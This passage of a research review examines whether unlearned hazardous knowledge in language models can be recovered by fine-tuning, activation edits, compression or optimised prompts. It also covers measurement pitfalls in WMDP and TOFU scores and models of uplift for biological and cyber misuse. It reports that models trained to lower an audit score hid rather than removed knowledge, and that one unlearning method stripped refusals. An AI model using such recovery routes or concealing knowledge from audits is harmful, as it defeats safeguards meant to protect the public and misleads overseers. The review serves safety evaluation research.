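| Probability of the right answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six tests for whether a text was in the training data | 0.579 |
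| J-Access, including words from the answers | 0.555 |
| Simpler reading of the same activations | 0.548 |
| J-Access, as specified before the experiment | 0.504 |

Adding J-Access to the other signals improved the prediction by only 0.0002. Even the best signal would rank a revived question above an unrevived one only 58 times in 100.

Song and colleagues also trained models to lower their J-Access score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the proportion of revived questions rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently hidden the knowledge from the audit without deleting it, so a low score is encouraging only if the model wasn't trained to achieve it. In some ordinary GradDiff and RMU models, at most 2.5% of questions revived. A separate test, which transplants activations between models, had classed the deletion in these models as deep. In models where the same test found only shallow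 deletion, 70% to 80% of questions revived.

### One blocked route or many lost facts?

Song and colleagues suggest, following earlier work on where unlearning acts inside a model, that fine-tuning disables a route the model uses to retrieve a whole group of facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. Retraining on a few of those facts would then reopen the route for all of them. This would explain why the total is predictable even though the single questions aren't. The total would depend on how badly the route is blocked, which is a property of the model that the audit can measure, while small accidents during the attack would determine which facts come back.

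Results on hazardous-knowledge questions support the idea of a shared route. In their work on layered unlearning, Qian and colleagues divided WMDP questions into four parts, unlearned all of them and retrained on one. With ordinary RMU, accuracy on each of the other three parts ended between 37% and 49%, regardless of which part they retrained on and whether they used questions or source texts. If unlearning had deleted each fact separately, accuracy on those three parts would have stayed near 25%.

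The layered version is designed to hide the parts by different mechanisms. After retraining on questions from the last part, its accuracy on the other three was 25%, 27% and 36%, compared with 43%, 42% and 40% for ordinary RMU. Recovery spread much less when the mechanisms overlapped less. Retraining on the source texts still brought the layered model to 33%, 42% and 47%, so the separation was far from complete.

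Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, show how a shared route could arise. They calculated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a small model also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much, and more distant facts about 8% as much. Most of what unlearning changes is therefore shared by many sentences of the same kind, so an attacker can repair it with others like them.

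They tested this in 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when damage to other material passed 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack later restored accuracy to that level at most, so what the model had lost before that point did not return. This suggests that unlearning can remove specific facts as well as block a shared route, and that the attack reverses only the blocking.

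*SHRED* (2026) looked for longer words from WMDP's correct answers in the forget texts, which developers use for unlearning. It found none for 54% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches for the rest were coincidences. For biology, 93% of the questions had a match. If unlearning on the forget texts still lowers the score on a question they don't cover, it must have disturbed something that the question shares with those texts.

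The facts may be related partly by their form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text with the same sentence structure but about other people or things restored forgotten answers, while retraining on text about the same subjects in a different format did not. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that topic was the main factor, so the role of form is still disputed.

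The explanation is weaker for single facts. If the model retrieved all of them equally well through one route, they should return together, but most attacks restore only some. Attributing the remaining variation to accidents during the attack does not explain why some facts return and others don't.

The near-random AUROC could also result from how revival was measured. Reisizadeh and colleagues warn that ROUGE is unreliable on TOFU because each answer is a whole sentence, and only a few of its words contain the fact being tested. For example, one reference answer gives the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date as Moshe Ben-David, and a reply with the wrong name would still match 11 of its 13 words. If many "revived" questions have only regained the form of the sentence, no internal signal could predict them well. Excess revival subtracts this effect from the total, since the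 control learns the same sentence forms, but it doesn't correct the labels on individual questions. Song and colleagues also left out questions that the models could already answer before the attack, which probably removed many of the facts with the strongest traces.

Sondej and Yang looked at 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack and found that accuracy had risen on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option for 52% of those 21 questions, but for only 14% of the other seven. The recovered questions may therefore be the ones that a working model can guess from their wording. This is weak evidence, because the researchers searched for a pattern and reported it on the same 28 questions, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eleven. But if the pattern holds, guessing would give well above 25% accuracy on the recovered questions, and even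 the corrected per-item figures are too high.

Whether a question counts as recovered can also depend on how it is scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) attacked models by fine-tuning them and scored their answers to WMDP biology questions in two ways. When it took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, accuracy returned to its original level. When it compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, accuracy recovered less.

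Repeating an attack with different random seeds and comparing the lists of returned questions would test the shared-route explanation directly. Suppose each run returns 40% of the questions. If chance decides which ones, only 16% of the questions would return in both of two runs, and 92% would return at least once in five. A question that stayed lost in one run would then be hardly less likely than the rest to return in another. If some facts are easier to restore, the lists would largely agree, and five runs together would return little more than one run does.

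Neither August 2026 study used hazardous knowledge. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so the models learned about them by fine-tuning, as with the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study. The models learned the Wikidata facts in their original training, but knowing someone's citizenship is much simpler than most of the knowledge WMDP tests.

### When the average is enough

The average is usually enough to compare two unlearning methods if the questions are a fair sample of a subject and matter about equally. It is also the quantity that an audit might be able to predict.

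WMDP questions don't all matter equally. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reviewed 128 of them and found 20 harmless, and these tended to be the more basic ones. The paper's unlearned model scored 37%. A model that answered all 20 harmless questions correctly and guessed on the other 108 would get about that score, and so would a model that had kept 16% of the knowledge behind every type of question. Only the first model would be a complete success, and telling the two apart requires the answers to individual questions.

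If a few questions carry most of the danger, a researcher can weight each lost question by its danger and divide the total weight of the questions that returned by the total weight of all the lost ones. In case 1 of the invented test, 200 of the 490 lost questions returned, so unweighted recovery is 41%. If 20 of the 490 carry half the total weight and the other 470 share the rest equally, weighted recovery is 69% when all 20 return and 21% when none do.

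Experts would have to set the weights, and they would disagree about some of them. The sample is also small, so if 40% of 20 questions return, the 95% margin is about 21 points on either side. Writing several differently worded questions for each critical fact would reduce the influence of lucky guesses and odd phrasing, but it would not increase the number of facts tested. Since no signal measured before an attack reliably predicts which facts will return, evaluators have to run the attacks and then test the model on the critical questions, preferably several times.

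## Does a restored test score mean usable knowledge?

A model can regain its score on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to state the facts the test covers, because the usual WMDP score doesn't require it to write an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines that score only by which of the four options the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives 0.3% to the right letter, 0.1% to each of the other three, and the remaining 99.4% to meaningless text. It gets full marks for the question, but would almost certainly write nonsense if asked to answer it. The attacked NPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be an example. It scored 56.4% while writing incoherent text.

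Supplying the right letters also takes very little information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* estimates that the right letters for 55% of the biology questions come to about 1,430 bits, while a computer-optimised prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold about 1,500. The answers would therefore fit in a prompt, but a search that uses fewer than ten questions could hardly find the answers to all the others. Such prompts can still raise scores without undoing unlearning. One prompt, which the researchers had optimised on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on the test itself, raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not gone through unlearning. As with fine-tuning, the result on an unlearned model depended on the scoring. An optimised prompt restored nearly all of the original accuracy when the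 model was scored on answer letters, but very little when it was scored on answer texts.

### What the attacked models wrote

The LessWrong post on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also examines the text that the attacked models wrote. The post comes from a 2026 project sprint run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and has not been peer reviewed. It covers six public models, each made to unlearn biology knowledge by a different method, and three ways of restoring that knowledge.

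One intervention cancelled the direction in the activations that controls refusal. Only the ILU-RMU model had a clean direction of this kind. Cancelling it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not improve, and the 95% interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points, so refusal was not keeping this model from answering. Another intervention cancelled the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, which produced the recovered shares of 57% for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU. The author also fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and this alone raised the RMU model from 28.1% to 69.5%.

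The controls were good for a project of this size. The author also cancelled random directions and a matched direction built the same way, and neither restored a significant amount. MMLU scores stayed flat when the author cancelled directions, so general repair doesn't explain those gains. The author also gave the original model the same maths training for comparison.

The model then generated text for questions whose answers had changed after the intervention and for questions it had answered correctly throughout. Each response fell into one of three groups: the reasoning supported the right answer; the letter was right but the text didn't support it (a format artifact); or the text was incoherent or contradicted the chosen letter.

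| Right answers | Supported | Format artifact | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly right | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly right | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

More than half of the newly right answers had no supporting reasoning. But only 60 to 63% of the answers that were right throughout had supporting reasoning, so much of the incoherence comes from the unlearned models rather than the recovery. In the RMU model, 37% of the answers in both groups had contradictory reasoning, compared with about 7% in the original model.

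The samples were small, probably about 30 answers per row, since every percentage in the table fits a whole number out of 30. If so, the 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, and chance could explain the difference between 40% and 63%. Pooling the two models gives 43% against 62%, a difference just larger than chance would usually produce. A smaller, unblinded reading after the maths training found a similar pattern.

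The comparison group is also imperfect. The RMU model scored barely above chance before the attack, so many of the answers that were "right throughout" probably began as lucky guesses. A better comparison would be between the newly right answers and the original model's responses to the same questions. The labels can also be wrong in both directions. A model that guesses a letter can write a plausible justification for it because the option is in the prompt, and a damaged model may retain the fact but express it badly.

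### Counting only supported answers

The quickest adjustment is to multiply the recovered share by the supported fraction. This lowers RMU's share from 57% to 23% and ILU-RMU's from 61% to 28%. Sampling error in RMU's supported fraction (40%) would alone put its adjusted share anywhere between about 13% and 33%.

This adjustment is too harsh on the attacked model because it applies the stricter standard only to the newly right answers. A fairer calculation applies it to every right answer. If about 7% of the original model's right answers were contradictory and the rest were supported, its accuracy falls from 73.2% to 68%. If the attacked RMU model kept every right answer it had before the attack, then 63% of those 28.0 points and 40% of the 25.9 points it gained are supported, for a total of 28%. The attacked model would then have 41% of the original's supported accuracy, compared with 74%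 when only the chosen letter is scored.

To calculate the share of the gap recovered, counting only supported answers, we also need to know how often the unlearned model's text supported its right answers before the attack. The post doesn't give this number. The share is 20% if the text supported those answers 63% of the time and 41% if it never did.

Under the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, about 31% of RMU's newly correct answers would be lucky guesses. Many of these are presumably also unsupported, so correcting for guessing and then discarding unsupported answers would subtract some of them twice. The adjusted figures show that 57% probably overstates what the attacked model could explain to someone, but they don't provide a reliable replacement for that number.

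### When the answer becomes more likely but never appears

Measuring the probability of a full written answer has a similar problem. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, another 2026 BlueDot project, tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on TOFU's invented authors. Its score is the probability the model gives to the words of the correct answer when shown the correct words up to that point.

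The score was 0.881 for the original model and 0.209 after unlearning with NPO. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised it to 0.353, which recovered about 21% of the drop (the post gives 22%). Pruning the model by setting the smallest 20% of its weights to zero recovered 42%, which implies a score of about 0.49. With the other two unlearning methods, no compression that left the model usable recovered more than 3%.

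The author then read the NPO model's answers to 20 questions, before compression and after each of these two kinds of compression. None of the answers reproduced the forgotten names, book titles or awards.

The ordinary words in a TOFU answer can raise this score even if the model is unlikely to produce the key fact, as they can with ROUGE, the word-matching score. Suppose a 13-word answer includes a two-word name, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to each ordinary word and 1% to each part of the name. The geometric average of the word probabilities is then 45%, but the chance that the model writes the name is one in 10,000.

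These results don't prove that the facts stayed hidden, because finding none in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and every result comes from a single run. Before compression, NPO scored 0.209, well above the 0.116 of a model never trained on the forgotten authors, although the post describes all three unlearned models as at or below that level. On a scale from that control (0%) to the original model (100%), NPO was at 12% before compression and 49% after pruning, so part of the apparent recovery potential was knowledge that unlearning had missed.

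Compression can restore much more knowledge than this. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), which drew attention to the problem, reported a model that retained 13% of its knowledge of a set of books after unlearning, but about 89% once it was compressed. That paper used a different unlearning method, different texts and a different measure, so the mild result for one small model shouldn't reassure anyone about compression in general.

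### Questions that give away their answers

Some WMDP questions don't require the knowledge they are meant to test. Sondej and Yang cite a question about what the "max_len" setting does in a software-testing tool. It sets the maximum length of a test input, which anyone could work out from the name.

The biology questions have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three large models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, while independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The researchers labeled these 405 shortcut questions and tested their own filtered and unfiltered models on them and on the rest.

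| Biology accuracy, % | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

A model with little or no hazardous knowledge can therefore score about 40%, well above the chance floor of 25%. The RMU version of Llama scored only 28%, so unlearning had probably disrupted both its knowledge and its ability to make sensible guesses about biology. If a Llama model that had never learned the material would also score 40%, then 12 of the 26 points that the attack restored could come from better guessing. With a floor of 40% instead of 25%, the attacked model would have 42% of the original's knowledge, not 60%. The 40% comes from a different model, so this only roughly indicates how much the choice of floor matters.

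Dropping the shortcut questions barely changes the strongly filtered model's score relative to the unfiltered model's. Its accuracy above chance is 54% of the unfiltered model's on the full test and 53% on the remaining questions. Either the filter missed some knowledge, or the remaining questions have shortcuts too.

To check, the researchers used a cloze format, which shows the model only the question and separately measures the probability it assigns to each of the four answers. This works for 1,076 of the 1,273 questions. The rest need visible options, for example because one option is "all of the above". The filtered models' scores fell to about chance, which suggests that comparing the options had helped them. But cloze questions are also harder, so a model with partial knowledge might fail them too.

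In one of the attacks, the researchers optimised a disturbance of the models' activations on 32 questions and tested it on others. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Someone who measured only multiple-choice scores would have reported recovered knowledge in models that had probably never learned it.

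Ordinary practice with the multiple-choice format matters less. After further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model gained only about two points on the 868 questions. But these models could already handle the format, and practice could raise the score more for a model that unlearning has disrupted.

A question may be sound even if a model can answer it from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model may infer the question from the options and then answer it from knowledge. Its method therefore asks models to write down the question they inferred, and counts a shortcut only if that question doesn't match the real one. Some of the 405 questions might pass this stricter check.

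Cloze questions can also detect forgetting that multiple-choice questions miss. In *POPS* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, gradient ascent lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5% to 40.2%, a relative loss of 8%, and cloze accuracy from 25.7% to 14.5%, a relative loss of 44%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both multiple-choice scores raises that test's relative loss to 18%, so guessing explains only part of the difference.

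### Knowledge that a low score misses

The opposite error is more worrying for safety. A model that fails the multiple-choice test may still give the information in free text. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice tests with open questions for 12 unlearning methods on WMDP and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked. It also overlooks damage to the text the model writes, particularly with methods such as NPO.

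Developers usually unlearn facts in a single form. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that this often suppresses the fact only in that form, and that rewording the question or changing the type of task can still bring it out. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on rephrased questions about the same scientific claims. Forgetting was strongest on true-or-false questions and on questions about whether a reason explains an assertion. It was weaker on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, so testing only true-or-false questions would have made the unlearning look more thorough than it was.

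This error also distorts recovery figures. If unlearning has mainly stopped a model from choosing the right answer letters, u is too low and the gap looks too wide. An attack that restores the model's ability to choose them is then counted as recovering facts that a user could already have obtained from the unlearned model.

An overall score can also hide differences between topics. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) examined a version of Llama-3-8B whose accuracy on a separate cybersecurity test had dropped to 16.8% after unlearning. The model was still proficient in some of the test's topics, including "collection".

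### Asking for an explanation or a procedure

Open-ended questions give the model no options to choose from, but they also make it more likely to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the options from WMDP's questions and rewrote the 830 that needed it. They then tested both versions on two models that had not gone through unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused in about 10% of its open-ended responses and Qwen3-8B in about 1%, while both almost always picked a letter when given the options. Whether a model picked the right letter did not predict whether it would refuse the open-ended version.

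The drop in refusals came mainly from the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction lowered the probability that it would begin a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. An open-ended recovery test doesn't include this instruction, so it has to record refusals separately from wrong answers.

Unlearning can change refusal as well. In the BlueDot project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the original model refused 98% of harmful requests and the IDK-AP version refused none. A developer who checked only the IDK-AP version's low biology score would miss that the model had also become more willing to help with harmful requests.

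A correct written answer doesn't show that a model can use the fact in practical work. Procedural tests come closer to showing this. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on 96 published laboratory protocols. Each task gives the model a scientist's request to extend or modify a protocol, and the model must give its reasons. A second model grades the response against each criterion separately, so the results can show which parts of the task went wrong. *K-Bench* (2026), which presents a new test and surveys similar work, reports that BioLP-bench inserts errors into protocols to see whether models detect them.

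*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) introduced TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark that is harder to solve from memory. Experts with PhDs wrote down protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that cannot be found online. For each protocol, they described what would happen if someone performed a step wrongly, and the model has to find the mistake. Unlike a question about a fact alone, this tests whether the model can connect the fact to an observed failure.

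These tests are designed for ordinary models and would be difficult to use for measuring recovery. A small model such as Llama-3-8B might fail nearly all the tasks even before unlearning, which would leave little recovery to measure. A stronger model would avoid that problem, but its score would depend on planning and general laboratory knowledge as well as on the removed facts. An attack that repaired those general abilities could therefore look like one that recovered the facts. Also testing the model on harmless procedures of similar difficulty would help distinguish between them. Another useful check would be to give the model the missing facts in the prompt. If it still failed, restoring those facts would not be enough for it to complete the task.

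## How could a restored share of knowledge translate into help with a harmful task?

The danger of restored knowledge depends on how much it adds to what someone planning harm could already do with their own knowledge, the internet and other models. Researchers call this addition uplift. A model can provide uplift even if it can't complete the whole task by itself.

### What uplift compares

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with the model, compared with the same person using other available resources:

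uplift = (chance of success with the model and other resources) − (chance of success with the other resources alone).

Nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, so trials estimate the two chances from separate groups of similar people.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also subtracts, though it compares the total risk with and without an AI assistant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides instead and calls the result "efficacy uplift". A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase but adds 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 50% is a 1.25-fold increase but adds 10 points. The difference is more useful for estimating harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm as the number of attempts × the chance of success × the harm per success.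 If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, the rise from 40% to 50% would add about 11 times as much expected harm as the rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Some researchers use "uplift" more broadly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a novice needs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support.

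Measured uplift can depend more on the comparison chosen than on the model. OpenAI's safety framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another current model. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best other model and 11% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 9 percentage points over the 2021 tools but 1 point over the best other model. The smaller figure is the right one for judging what a single release adds, but if every developer used it, each release could look harmless while the total risk kept rising.

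For an unlearned model, a researcher could also compare the same person's chances of completing the harmful task with the model before and after the recovery attack, which isolates the attack's effect. This comparison can still overstate the danger of releasing the model, because someone who can download and fine-tune its weights can usually download other models too. If one of those is equally capable and has not undergone unlearning, the attacked model offers no uplift over it, even after full recovery. Recovery matters most when the unlearned model is better than the available alternatives.

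### A share of what?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for people using the AI. A recovery experiment measures only the AI's score, and the share of the gap recovered compares that score with the same model's earlier scores.

Suppose a strong model scores 85% on four-choice questions, unlearning lowers its score to 25%, and an attack raises it to 55%. The attack has restored half of the lost score. A weaker, unaltered model might also score 55%. After correction for guessing, both models know about 40% of the answers, so half of the strong model's original knowledge is as much as all of the weaker model's. A third model might start at 35%, fall to 25% and return to 35%. It has recovered 100% of its lost score but knows only about 13% of the answers.

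Two models with equal scores can differ in how much they help an attacker, because using facts in a real project also takes reasoning. The strong model probably kept most of its reasoning ability through unlearning, so at 55% it could be considerably more useful than the weaker model with the same score.

Using an absolute score avoids part of this problem. One of the warning lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes an expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. The attacked strong model would score just below that. But Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored 64.4% before unlearning, and it seems unlikely to be more useful in a laboratory than an expert. So absolute scores let us compare models, but we still have to estimate a person's chance of success from them.

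### Three possible relations

The simplest assumption is that each piece of knowledge helps on its own and by the same amount, so a model with half of the knowledge gives half of the help. This could be roughly right for someone who wants many small, separate jobs done faster, or for cyberattacks that need little skill and that attackers repeat very often. Anterola and colleagues estimate that such attacks account for about 73% of the additional cyber harm from AI, though they attribute this large share to how they set up their estimate.

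In a chain, every step has to succeed. If there are ten independent steps, and the model is the only source and supplies what each step needs with probability q, then

chance of success = q¹⁰.

In the substitution case, the task is still a chain of steps, but other sources fill some of the gaps in the model's knowledge. If they supply half of what the model lacks, the chance of success at each step rises from q to q + (1 − q) / 2. The table is an illustration with ten unnamed steps and invented probabilities, so its figures are not estimates for any real task.

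| Chance that the model supplies a step | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, if proportional (full knowledge = 100%) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Success, if every step must succeed | 0.1% | 3% | 35% |
| Success, if other sources supply half of the rest | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Success with the other sources alone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When a task has ten steps that must all succeed, improvements in per-step success add most when the rate is already high. Raising the rate from 50% to 70% adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 65. Unlearning that removed only a tenth of what a fully informed model knew would therefore cut its user's chance of success by about two-thirds, and an attack that restored that tenth would reverse the entire reduction.

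For the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which recovered 57% of its gap, the estimated help depends heavily on the choice of relation. After correction for guessing, the original model knew 64% of the answers and the attacked model 39%. If these were also the chances of supplying each step (a large assumption), the attacked model would provide 60% of the original's help under the proportional relation but only 0.6% in the chain. If other sources supplied half of the steps each model missed, the original would raise a person's chance of success from 0.1% to 14%. The attacked model would raise it to 2.5%, providing about 18% of the original's uplift.

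The chance of success also depends on the number of steps. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole task has a 0.1% chance with ten steps, 3% with five and 25% with two. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. In their model, an attack would most likely come from a powerful actor, although weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. A tool that makes several steps unnecessary could therefore help a novice more than a model that knows somewhat more about each step.

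### Other sources can raise uplift or cancel it

A common argument for low risk is that a model adds nothing by supplying information that is already online. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They criticise an early study for having no internet-only comparison, and they found no statistically significant uplift in the later studies that included one and reported a test. The newest model named in those studies was Claude 3, so their conclusion may not hold for current models.

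In the ten-step chain, though, other sources can also make the model more useful. Alone, a model that supplies half of the steps gives a 0.1% chance of completing the chain, and so do the other sources. Together they give a 6% chance, because each fills some of the other's gaps. The figures below show how this chance changes as the other sources improve and the model stays the same.

| Chance that other sources supply a step | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift, points |
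|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 4.7 |

Uplift is largest for people who have some other sources of information, including their own training, but still need help. It is small for people who have almost no other sources and for people who hardly need help. This pattern fits the suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that users with basic university-level training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

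These figures assume that the gaps in the two sources are unrelated. If the internet and the model cover the same half of the steps, having both leaves the chance of success at 0.1%, but if they cover opposite halves, success is certain. The restored share is the same in both cases, so whether the restored knowledge is available elsewhere can matter far more than how much was restored.

Some of the knowledge that WMDP tests is probably available elsewhere. Li and colleagues say that its biology questions on making an agent mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can find through routine online searches. Restoring a model's ability to answer these questions would show that unlearning had failed, but it would give little extra help to someone with an internet connection.

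In cybersecurity, a source can replace skill as well as information. Li and colleagues note that finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing a program to exploit it can take years, but people with much less skill can use the program once someone has packaged it. Knowing how to write such a program then makes a model less useful to those people, though knowing how to use one may make it more useful.

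### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain is correct if each one is the chance of passing a step given that the person has passed all the earlier ones. The illustration also assumes that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next, which is rarely true. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a team that gets through one difficult laboratory stage and is then more likely to get through the next, because both need similar skills.

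If the steps are completely dependent, someone who can do one can do them all, so a 50% chance per step gives a 50% chance overall, instead of the 0.1% expected if the steps were independent. The chain model then gives the same result as the proportional one. Unlearning may itself make the steps somewhat dependent. If a recovery attack reopens a route that many facts share, the facts needed for several steps may return together.

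Anterola and colleagues also discuss a test in which AI models try to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. If each step had instead had a 69% chance of success, based on that average, we would expect about six completed attacks in a million attempts.

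The prediction fails because a run that stops early also misses every later step, so an average of 22 steps doesn't mean that a model fails a random third of them. If each step had the same chance of success and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 22 would mean that about 46% of runs were complete. Both results are compatible with that figure, since ten runs leave a wide margin of error. An average WMDP score is also a poor substitute for the chance of passing each step.

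Expert estimates can be far off too. Anterola and colleagues took estimates for each phase of a ransomware attack from an earlier study and multiplied them to get an overall chance of 8.4%. Mythos Preview's measured rate on the network test was about 60%. They warn that the two attacks have different difficult phases, so the comparison doesn't refute the formula. It does suggest that people shouldn't rely on multiplying estimates taken from another study.

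Some steps can also be completed by more than one route. If any one of three independent routes is enough, and each works 30% of the time, the step succeeds about 66% of the time. Treating it as a single 30% step would understate the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Anterola and colleagues think two of the six stages in their biological chain have multiple routes like this, although they acknowledge that experts may disagree.

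Repeated attempts have a similar effect if the person can see which step failed. Three independent tries at each step raise the chance of passing that step from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps from 0.1% to 26%. Three tries at the entire chain raise the chance of completing it only to 0.3%. Feedback also makes a model that gives several different answers more useful, because the person may be able to try each one.

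How much repeated attempts help depends on the task. When a program fails, it often does so within seconds, while a mistake in a laboratory may not show for days. On the network test, giving the models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. That is consistent with repeated attempts helping in cyberattacks. But if the model lacks a fact, asking again may only produce the same mistake.

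### When practical skill is the bottleneck

Peppin and colleagues also argue that getting information is only an early step toward an attack. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and some estimates they cite suggest that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They therefore want researchers to study all the steps instead of testing only what models know. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly distinguishes help with knowledge from "real uplift", which includes practical skill usually gained through years of work.

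Such a bottleneck limits the difference that restored knowledge can make, but it doesn't change the ratio. Suppose the ten-step chain has an extra practical step that succeeds 1% of the time whatever the model knows. An attack that raises the success rate of each original step from 70% to 90% would then raise overall success from 0.03% to 0.35%. The ratio is still about 12, but the difference shrinks from 32 percentage points to about a third of a point. Reporting only the ratio would hide most of the bottleneck's protection.

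The reassurance depends on the model being unable to help with the practical step. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) divides unwritten ("tacit") knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. An AI assistant would largely be unable to teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. But it could pass on small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely write down, and it could combine knowledge normally spread across several specialists.

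Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task. This is good evidence that the necessary instructions can be put into words, but weaker evidence that a novice could follow them, because Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves.

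Li and colleagues anticipated the bottleneck objection to WMDP. They reply that automation and outsourcing may remove practical obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get around obstacles to obtaining materials or equipment. Finally, they argue that, "to a first approximation", knowledge of more dangerous threats still raises the expected damage despite the remaining bottlenecks. That seems right, but it would be true even if the extra knowledge gave too little help to matter.

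Anterola and colleagues think the physical and practical barriers in biology are effective now but weakening, so their protection needs regular checks. In cybersecurity, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for bottlenecks in representative attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. By this approach, a small recovery of knowledge about a stage that normally stops attackers deserves more attention than a large recovery about a stage they find easy.

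### Confident mistakes

The substitution formula also assumes that a person can tell when the model is wrong and turn to another source. A person who always follows the model gets no benefit from other sources. If the model is right 70% of the time, that person completes all ten steps 3% of the time instead of 20%. If it is right 40% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.01%, below the 0.1% the person would have had without the model.

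A partly restored model could plausibly hinder a user more than the unlearned model did. Before the attack, the model might have written obvious nonsense, which a user would ignore. Afterwards, it might write fluently but still be wrong about most of the difficult points, and each mistake could waste days of the user's work. The usual WMDP score can't reveal this problem, because the model must choose an option for every question and the score doesn't distinguish a confident error from an admission of ignorance. Trained users are probably less likely to be misled, since they can check more of the answers.

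A model that makes errors could mislead a novice but still help an expert who recognises which parts of its answers are right, so developers shouldn't rely on those errors for protection.

### Rare facts and uneven tests

Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and other sources supply eight of them. How much a model helps then depends entirely on whether it knows the other two. It may still lack both after recovering 80% of its lost knowledge, or have both after recovering 20%.

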